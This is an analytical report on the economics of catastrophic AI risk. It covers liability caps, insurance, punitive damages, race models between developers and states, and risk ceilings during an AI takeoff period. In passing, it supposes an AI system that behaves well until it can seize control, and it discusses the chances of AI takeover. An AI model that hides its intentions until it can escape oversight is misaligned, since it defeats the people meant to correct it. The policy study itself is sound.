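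In the running example, the developer likewise cannot pay $5 trillion out of $1 trillion, but it could pay society's expected loss of $500 billion before taking the step. If charged that amount, it would go ahead only for a gain above $500 billion, as society would want. Damages after a disaster give the right incentive only if the penalty limit is at least H, but a charge in advance only needs the limit to be at least q × H.

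Even when extinction is unlikely, the expected harm may be more than a developer can pay. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, extinction would do $8 quadrillion of harm, and a 1% chance of it would require a charge of $80 trillion. A developer with $1 trillion could pay only if the chance were below 1 in 8,000. A charge that nobody can afford would still work as a ban if someone stopped developers from going ahead without paying. But a fine for not paying could take no more than B, so a developer with enough to gain would ignore it. Stopping that developer would take the power to prevent the step, because a higher charge would make no difference.

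### Ways to raise the expected loss

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 to charge for catastrophic risk through ordinary lawsuits. If an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that goes along with the risk of catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. At its simplest, the calculation is

punitive damages = (q × H) ÷ a

where a is the chance that the step leads to a smaller accident over which someone can sue. Multiplied by that chance, the award equals the expected harm of the catastrophe. Suppose a step carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. If smaller accidents have a 5% chance, the right award is $200 billion. If they have a 0.5% chance, it is $2 trillion, which is more than the developer in the example has.

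The method therefore needs warning accidents to be much more common than catastrophes. The two must also have the same causes, or a developer could avoid the damages by preventing only the small accidents. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to seize control might provide no warning accidents at all. Trout adds that American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and that doing so might be unconstitutional. Trout also argues that courts' estimates of the risk would be erratic, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research.

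Compulsory insurance would turn the threat of a future judgment into a premium that the developer pays now. Firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can observe care, it will charge less for more of it, and the customer will take the level of care that is best for society. If the insurer can't observe care, a fully insured customer has no reason to take any. The developer in the earlier example would then do no safety work, leaving the chance of disaster at 10% instead of 1%. A premium of $500 billion would at least give it a reason to reconsider the step.

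*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction and compares insurance with a rule requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets. Such a rule can shut out firms that it would be better to let in, and for a $5 trillion disaster it would shut out nearly every firm.

The main objection to compulsory insurance for AI is that insurers have too little capital. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.4% of the harm in the example. The article concludes that insurance would do little about the penalty limit of the largest developers, but supports a mandate for other reasons. A specialised insurer owned by the developers could pay for safety research that benefits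 all of them and correct founders who underestimate the risks.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes strict liability for AI catastrophes, modeled on nuclear power, with compulsory insurance and a cap to keep premiums affordable. Trout reports that nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and that members of one insurer must join an industry body that once brought about the dismissal of a company's chief executive. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

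Neither half of this argument is reassuring for the threshold model. In the earlier example, a developer spends $3.5 billion on safety with $200 billion at stake and $9 billion with $1 trillion at stake, so a higher cap does increase care if further safety spending keeps reducing risk. And when a developer's next step is too dangerous, society wants it to do less. Trout meant the cap to be well above what developers could pay, but $200 billion no longer is. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that cap would now reduce the expected liability for a 10% chance of disaster from $100 billion to $20 billion.

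Trout would have the government charge the premium for risks that no insurer will take. Developers would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size, based on a survey of experts about the chance of various disasters. The experts, some of whom work for the developers, would earn more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, a method meant to reward honesty. The government would use the fees to support safety research. This comes closest to charging q × H in advance, but q is hard to estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. If the experts said 1% when the truth was 10%, the fee in the example would be $50 billion instead of $500 billion. Developers would gain from an underestimate, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

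Another way to find more money is to make rivals pay. American nuclear operators already do this when an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed something similar for AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Five developers, each with $1 trillion to lose, could together cover the cost of the $5 trillion disaster. If they had to share that cost and one of them planned a step with a 10% chance of disaster, each of the other four would expect to lose $100 billion and would pay up to that amount to prevent the step. Adding the developer's own expected loss gives $500 billion, which is equal to society's expected loss.

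But the developer itself still has only $1 trillion to lose, so nothing changes unless its rivals can see the danger and agree on a way to stop it. Competition law may make such agreements difficult. The scheme would also be hard on a careful company that went bankrupt because of a careless one.

A bill introduced in the Rhode Island senate in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who had not used the model. Victims would be spared the difficult task of proving carelessness, but the bill would not raise the penalty limit. For the developer in the table with $1.75 trillion, moving from negligence to strict liability would reduce safety spending from $21.4 billion to $12.2 billion. It would also raise the gain needed for the step from $21.4 billion to $25.5 billion, still well below the $43.7 billion that society would want.

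### The case against heavy liability

Developers don't keep all the benefits of what they build. Suppose a step would bring the developer $300 billion and its customers another $300 billion, with an expected loss to society of $500 billion. The step is worth taking because the total benefit exceeds the expected loss, but a developer that had to pay for all of the expected harm would refuse. A penalty limit partly corrects this by making the developer pay for only some of the harm. But the limit applies whether or not customers benefit, so it would also allow a step that brought them nothing. Trout cites the benefits to others as one reason to keep premiums affordable.

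Liability can also slow the adoption of safer technology and keep small competitors out. It may not be very useful for preventing harm to a developer's own customers, since customers avoid products they know to be unsafe. This argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be customers.

Paying for small harms leaves a developer with less to lose in a large one. If lawsuits had already taken $800 billion of its $1 trillion, a 10% chance of disaster would cost it only $20 billion in expectation, and it might take steps that it would have refused when it was richer. Heavy damages for ordinary harms could therefore weaken deterrence against disasters, unless those damages had already made the developer more careful.

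### Does the limit grow with the developer?

The penalty limit has risen so far, whereas the pessimistic argument assumes that it stays fixed while the gain from dangerous steps grows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gave Anthropic's value as about $60 billion in early 2025. By November 2026 its value was 29 times as high, so the owners had 29 times as much to lose.

How much this helps depends on what else grows. In the table below, the chance of disaster is 10%. The gain starts at $10 billion and doubles with each generation of technology, as before. The penalty limit starts at $1 trillion and the harm at $5 trillion.

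| Penalty limit | Harm from a disaster | Developer goes ahead | Society would want it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 4th doubling | 6th doubling |
| Doubles each generation | Fixed | 6th doubling | 6th doubling |
| Fixed | Doubles each generation | 4th doubling | never |
| Doubles every two generations | Doubles each generation | 7th doubling | never |
| Doubles each generation | Doubles each generation | never | never |

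If the limit keeps pace with the gain, the developer makes the same choice as society in both cases, even though in the last row it could pay for at most a fifth of the harm. A limit that grows more slowly only delays the step.

There is some reason to expect the gain and the limit to grow together. A company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect, so a developer with more lucrative steps ahead of it is usually worth more today. The yardstick also lets the developer keep its gain after a disaster, which is generous. If a disaster wiped out the gain as well, the developer would go ahead only when G > q × (B + G), or equivalently

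G > B × q ÷ (1 − q)

as long as the harm exceeded everything it owned. With $1 trillion to lose, this raises the deterrence threshold only from $100 billion to $111 billion at a 10% chance of disaster, but from $500 billion to $1 trillion at a 50% chance.

However, a share price can fall as quickly as it rose, and the potential gain from a single large step could exceed what the company is worth. Owners can also move wealth out of reach by paying out profits as dividends, or by borrowing against the company's computers so that lenders have first claim on them. The developer can then become more capable every year without having much more to lose.

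## How rivals change what a developer will risk

Fear of being ruined by a disaster can restrain a developer even if nobody would be left to sue it. That fear is weaker if a rival might cause the same disaster anyway.

The yardstick can cover this with one change. Let q still be the chance of disaster if the developer goes ahead, and let w be the chance of disaster if it waits. If a disaster costs the developer B no matter who causes it, the developer goes ahead when

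G > (q − w) × B

In the running example, q is 10% and B is $1 trillion. Without rivals, w is zero and the developer needs a gain above $100 billion. If a rival has a 50% chance of taking an equally dangerous step in the developer's place, w is 5% and the developer needs a gain above $50 billion. If the rival is certain to take that step, any gain is enough.

The gain, G, also changes because it now includes whatever the developer avoids by not losing to its rival. Fear of losing leads to pre-emption, acting earlier than one would like because a rival may act first. Published models of AI races differ mainly in how much waiting reduces the chance of disaster and how bad it is to come second.

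### Safety as the price of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Its capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

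A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a disaster no worse than losing to a rival.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays if s × e is greater than Δ. The safest the leader can be without inviting this is

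s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 it would choose 0.6, and with an enmity of 0.3 or less it could afford to be completely safe.

If two bitter enemies can each have a capability anywhere between 0 and 2, there is a 75% chance that the lead is smaller than 1, in which case the leader takes some risk. Small leads are more likely than large ones, so the risk in those cases averages 56%. The overall chance of disaster is the product of the two, 42%.

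### When knowing more raises the risk

The same race is perfectly safe if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose both teams start at full safety and one lowers its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by half a point, which adds half a point to its expected payoff because success is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of catastrophe, which cancels the gain.

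If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. Weak teams are therefore reckless but seldom win, and the chance of disaster is 33%. The table gives the chance of disaster for this race and two others, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' equations with µ = 2.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
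|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Full information is dangerous here because close rivals learn that they are close, but it isn't always the worst case. If capability matters less (µ = 1) and enmity is 0.5, two teams run a 42% risk when fully informed and a 56% risk when each knows only its own capability. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows either team's capability.

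The result depends a good deal on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. AI developers know roughly where they stand because public tests rank their released models, but those tests don't cover unreleased ones.

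### Racing at an expected loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that developers may keep racing even if ruin would be so bad that the prize was no longer worth the risk. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

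Above a critical number of firms, each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI and races anyway. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe would cost every firm 100, and AGI brings a 20% chance of catastrophe no matter who builds it. With n equally fast firms, each expects

(80% × 100) / n − 20% × 100 = 80/n − 20

Two firms would each expect to gain 20. Four would expect to break even, and five would each expect to lose 4. But a firm that left the five-firm race would still suffer any catastrophe, with no chance of the prize, so it would expect to lose 20. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda giving the same reason, that firms outside the market suffer the catastrophe too, so they may as well take part and hope to win. In the full model, extra firms also raise the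 chance of catastrophe, so the critical number is smaller than this example suggests.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. This is probably because speed both helps a firm beat its rivals and makes AGI arrive earlier. In the two-firm race, an early arrival is welcome. Extra resources would bring AGI soon anyway, so a firm saves less time by hurrying and can put a larger share of its resources into safety.

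In the five-firm race, each firm would prefer AGI to arrive late, so it has some reason to go slowly. Extra resources weaken that reason, because the other firms would soon finish even if one held back. Each firm still wants to win as much as before, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. But it is hard to know whether an industry has more or fewer firms than the critical number. That number is four in the example, but it would be eight if each firm lost 50 instead of 100 in the catastrophe.

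Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to a slower, safer course. The effect may be modest. In the three-lab race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab puts half its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule made all three labs cut back that far, the chance would fall to 6%.

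Fear of ruin restrains labs in that model, but a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger and risks losing the lead. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as labs acting together would require. If being early didn't help a lab win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be only 12%. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper sets the advantage of finishing early so that labs race at the assumed speed.

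### The suicide region

Tan's claim that the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect when competitors deploy follows from a comparison of two payoffs. In the version of the paper that Tan revised in May 2026, two players are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and has a value V, of which the other player receives a share S. Otherwise it ruins both players, at a cost of D to each. Their expected payoffs are

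Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

which doesn't contain D.

Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion, that AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, that ruin would cost each player $1 trillion and that the winner takes everything. Leading is then better than following if AGI is worth more than $111 billion, but the leader expects a net gain only if AGI is worth more than $222 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If AGI is worth $150 billion, the leader expects to lose $65 billion and the follower $100 billion, so a player that is sure its rival will deploy chooses to lead.

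If ruin were ten times as costly, players would still deploy once AGI was worth $111 billion, but they would need it to be worth $1.22 trillion to expect a profit. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of values over which players deploy at an expected loss, because it raises the break-even value without making them more willing to deploy.

A worse catastrophe can make a player more willing to deploy if it believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of causing ruin at 10% and its rival's at 20%, going first reduces its expected loss from ruin by $100 billion. That is enough to cover the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium and finds the reasoning behind it in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at most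 one of them can be right. By the same formula, a player that thought its own AGI was more dangerous than its rival's would have an extra reason to wait.

D disappears only under the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other is certain to deploy just as soon and just as dangerously. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which players decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if misaligned AGI would do enough harm.

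Allowing some doubt about the rival changes the result. If the rival would deploy only with probability r, the value of AGI above which a player goes first (with S = 0) becomes

[I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D] / π

At r = 90%, this is $122 billion if ruin costs $1 trillion, $222 billion if it costs $10 trillion, and $1.22 trillion if it costs $100 trillion. Even if waiting has only a 10% chance of preventing the race's final step, a bad enough catastrophe can deter a player.

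People who favour racing tend to think r is high. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, r depends partly on what the player does, and a player that treats it as fixed underestimates the value of holding back.

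Tan also predicts that a warning shot, a serious accident short of global ruin, would not slow the race unless governments changed the rewards and penalties in response. That follows if players learn from the accident only that ruin is worse than they thought, but they could also learn that it is more likely. If the estimated chance of safe deployment fell from 90% to 50%, the value at which players deploy would rise from $111 billion to $200 billion, because a winner would be less likely to enjoy its prize.

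### Making the leader pay or share

Shared ruin does not affect the comparison, so Tan looks for a cost that falls only on whoever deploys. A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if AGI were worth more than $333 billion. A private liability of $2 trillion, twice each player's cost of ruin, would raise the players' threshold to the same $333 billion. A liability of $1 trillion would still raise it to $222 billion. Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

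In Tan's formula, a developer pays the liability only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. But Tan's practical proposal is a deposit that a developer would lose for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. Like the advance charges described earlier, the deposit could be smaller than the liability, because a certain loss of $200 billion would deter as much as a 10% chance of losing $2 trillion. But the planner in the model considers only the two players. If the disaster did $5 trillion of harm to the whole world, AGI would have to be worth $667 billion to justify the risk, and the deposit would have to be $500 billion.

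Sharing the prize works from the other side, by making it less bad to come second. The share at which the players' threshold equals the planner's is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

In the example, this share is one third. It would rise to 48% if the loss from ruin were ten times as large, but it never reaches half, so the remedy remains arithmetically possible however large the liability. At an equal split, neither player would want to go first, because the leader would pay for deployment and receive no more than the follower. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay on the grounds that people can recover from a late start but not from global ruin.

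The follower also has to believe that it will receive its share from the winner, which is hard if winning brings overwhelming power. Getting firms to sign may be easier, since *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that they often gain by joining a pledge to share very large profits.

Sharing discoveries could have a similar effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning a rival's position can make a race more dangerous, but that disclosure doesn't remove the lead, as publishing the findings would. Late or partial publication would leave some of the lead in place, and foreign competitors could also use any published findings.

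The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord may reduce risk but will not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster.

### Recklessness among players who fear ruin

Tan's players choose when to deploy but not how dangerous their technology is then. Players in Polborn's (2025) model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, choose the level of danger by deciding how much freedom to allow their technology, such as how much an AI system may do independently. More freedom makes the technology more competitive, but at some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that destroys every player. Only the player that allows the most freedom can trigger the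 catastrophe.

A player more cautious than its rival can therefore catch up without adding danger. In the yardstick's terms, q and w are equal for every player below the top, so ruin doesn't affect the decision, just as it doesn't for Tan. The player that values victory most sets the amount of freedom that all players end up allowing. Extreme recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because a player that held back alone would only reduce its own chance of winning.

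Polborn uses a numerical example to show how safe the best equilibrium can be. Each player values winning only a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. A single such developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway. With two, the result depends on how decisive an advantage is. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7% if 10% more freedom improves a player's odds of winning by a third, and 42% if it multiplies those odds by 17. Both players would be much better off if neither took any risk, but then either could win almost for certain by taking a little.

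Polborn uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate these attitudes to risk. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic bomb might make the ocean or the atmosphere explode. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any such risk, but he later settled on a limit of about three in a million. In the model, his first attitude corresponds to placing no value on victory. One player with that attitude would not make the world safer if its rival were willing to gamble.

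Polborn also finds that catastrophe is most likely with two rivals. In the more decisive version of the example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while each player still loses everything in a catastrophe. This seems to contradict Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, where more firms mean more danger. In the later model, firms gain speed by taking resources away from safety, and they do this more when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms. In the earlier model, loosening restrictions takes no resources. A merger that reduced three developers to two would therefore make the race safer in the later model and more dangerous in the earlier one, though both suggest that a single developer would be safer than two.

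### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two selfish states could both want a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Each state either races or pauses. The chance of disaster is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 when the winner takes everything, and a disaster is worth −C. Roussel and colleagues let disaster be far worse than total defeat, whereas Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C at zero, which makes it no worse.

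In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, each wins half the time if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time, at the level of unpredictability that Roussel and colleagues use in their main case. A state does best to pause if C is at least 1.6 when its rival pauses, or at least 8.9 when its rival races. Between these values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust, much as in Carlsmith's example of the two countries. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If defeat were worth 0.3, the two thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

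Fear of ruin can restrain a state whose rival is racing in this model, but not in Tan's, because here a state that pauses can still win. It continues with full safety precautions and has an 18% chance of beating its rival, in which case the world is safe. Pausing therefore reduces the total chance of disaster from 15% to 12.3%, and if C is large enough, that small reduction is worth the lost chance of victory. If pausing meant certain defeat, the chance of disaster would be 15% either way. C would then cancel, as D does in Tan's model, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make a state pause alone.

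The cautious state's chance of winning quickly disappears as the race becomes more predictable. Roussel and colleagues measure unpredictability by σ, which is small when a slight lead almost decides the race. The table shows how large C must be for two equal states. The first and last columns of results come from their formulas. The middle column uses the same payoffs but lets a state choose any level of safety, instead of only a full pause or a 15% risk.

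| σ | Mutual pause is stable | Mutual pause is stable if states can cut safety slightly | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 9 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 49 | about 9 million |

Allowing only two policies may make a mutual pause look more stable than it is. A state that wants to overtake a pausing rival must accept a 15% risk all at once. If it could accept a 1% risk instead, it would often be tempted to, especially in a predictable race. Polborn's players can loosen their restrictions by as little as they like, which helps explain why they can be so reckless even though they fear ruin ten times as much as they value victory (corresponding to C = 10).

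In an unequal race, the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose σ is 0.1 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader pauses even when the laggard races, but the laggard races even when the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, some laggards are more cautious. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

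Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how much worse a government thinks disaster would be than losing to a rival. Greater concern also wouldn't be enough to restrain a government that thought its rival would go ahead regardless.

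Reliable monitoring could change that belief. Tan notes that a leader that can see its rival is years from deploying AGI has no need to pre-empt, and can wait until deployment is worth the risk to itself. In the example, it would wait until AGI was worth $222 billion instead of $111 billion. The same monitoring could show a laggard that the leader was about to finish. If the winner took everything, the laggard might then deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

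## Adding growth: how long until the threshold is crossed

Penalties and rivals determine how much a developer must stand to gain before it takes a dangerous step. Growth determines how soon it gets there. The running example has counted generations of technology without saying how long a generation lasts. If the private gain doubles every d years and the expected loss stays fixed, the developer goes ahead after

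time = d × log2(expected loss ÷ present gain)

The logarithm is the number of times the gain must still double to reach the threshold. In the example, the gain must grow tenfold, from $10 billion to $100 billion, which takes 3.3 doublings. If each doubling takes a year, the developer holds back for another 3.3 years.

Heavier penalties delay the crossing only a little. Doubling the penalty limit to $2 trillion adds one year. Raising it to $5 trillion adds 2.3 years, and raising it further adds nothing, because the developer would already be paying for all the harm. Slower growth helps more. If the gain doubled every two years, the developer would hold back for 6.6 years.

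### When the penalty limit grows too

Suppose the expected loss also grows, doubling every D years. The time becomes

time = log2(expected loss ÷ present gain) ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

as long as D is longer than d. If the expected loss starts above the gain and grows at least as fast, the gain never catches up. The table keeps d at one year and assumes that the harm from a disaster always exceeds the penalty limit.

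| Penalty limit doubles every | Developer goes ahead after |
|---|---|
| (fixed) | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 10 years |
| 13 months | 43 years |
| 12 months or less | never |

If the harm stayed at $5 trillion instead, the developer would go ahead after 5.6 years at the latest.

The pessimistic argument therefore depends more on how fast the gain grows relative to the limit than on whether a limit exists. Even a limit that rises forever will fail to restrain the developer if the gain rises faster. Safety progress makes it harder for the limit to keep up, because it lowers the developer's expected loss. If the chance of disaster halved every two years while the gain doubled every year, the limit would have to double every eight months to keep pace.

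Company accounts give a rough idea of both rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in 2026 so far. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Its market value, used here as a proxy for its penalty limit, doubled every four to five months between early 2025 and November 2026.

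If the gain in the example grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue, tenfold a year, the developer would go ahead after one year if the limit stayed fixed, after 3.6 years if the limit doubled every five months, and after about ten years if it doubled every four months. The answer is therefore sensitive to the difference between the two growth rates, which nobody can measure well. These figures aren't forecasts, because growth would have to slow well before the ten years were up. At tenfold a year, a gain of $10 billion would reach $100 trillion in four years, close to the yearly output of the world economy.

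Growth can also speed up. Suppose the gain takes a year to double and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The developer then goes ahead only slightly sooner, after 2.6 years instead of 3.3. But in this model the gain becomes infinite within five years, so it would overtake any limit that doubled at a steady pace, however fast. Real growth would meet some obstacle first, though a period of acceleration could still push the gain past a limit that had kept up until then.

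### Danger that accumulates

In the yardstick, disaster is a gamble on a single step. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead treats danger as a hazard that accumulates for as long as it lasts. To find the chance of catastrophe over a period, one adds up the hazard and uses

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe. No threshold separates a safe period from a dangerous one here, and even a small constant hazard will almost certainly end in catastrophe if it lasts long enough. But if safety work halved the hazard every year, the chance would never exceed 16%, however long development continued. Growth rates matter here too, but now the risk depends on how fast danger grows relative to safety knowledge.

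Gan applies this to a "takeoff period", which begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles its speed. Together with the tenfold speed-up from better AI, this growth makes capability research 28 times faster over 18 months. Capability rises slowly at first, taking about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more months to cover the other half.

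### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard formula given earlier includes two dangers, which Gan calls state hazard and step hazard. State hazard builds up each month a system is in use, because the system could act against its developer's intentions at any time. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it doesn't depend on how long the training takes.

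Slowing down therefore has mixed effects. Suppose a stretch of development takes a year, with a state hazard of 1% a month and a step hazard totaling 0.12 over the stretch. Without safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 21%. At half speed, the developer takes the same steps but spends twice as long among dangerous systems, so the chance rises to 30%. If safety research halves both hazards every eight months, the chance is about 14% at either speed.

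Gan's scenario is kinder to delay because most of the danger lies at the end. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.2 a month (a hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1), and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. A pause at the start costs little exposure and gives safety researchers time to prepare for what comes later. For a short pause, the total hazard falls for each month of waiting by

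m × A − w

where m is how fast safety knowledge grows, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The saving shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current system is so dangerous, and so little of the journey remains, that waiting adds more risk than it removes. None of the rules Gan studies requires a developer to withdraw its newest system, which could make a late pause safer.

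A year-long pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the developer then follows its original path. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same model, halving the share of computing power spent on capability research lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22, because computing power keeps growing.

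State hazard also weakens deterrence, much as a rival does. If the hazard stayed at its final level for a month, continuing at full speed would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe, but stopping would still leave a 45% chance. A developer with $1 trillion to lose would count only the 25-point difference, an expected loss of about $250 billion, as the cost of continuing.

Gan takes the 18 months, like the 75% risk, from the AI Futures Project rather than estimating it. Gan notes that a group of forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan also guesses at the power of safety research, setting it so that a year's pause with ordinary safety work cuts the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a system of outside risk assessments and government limits. Finally, Gan assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff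 period does.

### What a risk ceiling does

A risk ceiling is a cap on the hazard in any month. The AI Futures Project suggests 1% per company, as judged by outside assessors. Gan's scenario uses about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. Development at full speed exceeds that total from month 13. A developer that reaches the ceiling must slow down, and in Gan's version it moves the freed computing power into safety research. It can speed up again as the hazard falls.

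Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. The shortest possible wait resembles the time to the deterrence threshold:

time = halving time × log2(unprotected hazard ÷ ceiling)

With all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17 months. A ceiling twice as strict would add only 2.9 months. If safety research were half as productive, though, the wait would double to 34 months.

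That matters because a rival could catch up. Gan allows a year's delay, which gives the developer 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed in the scenario, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator that promised to meet both would be relying on an assumption.

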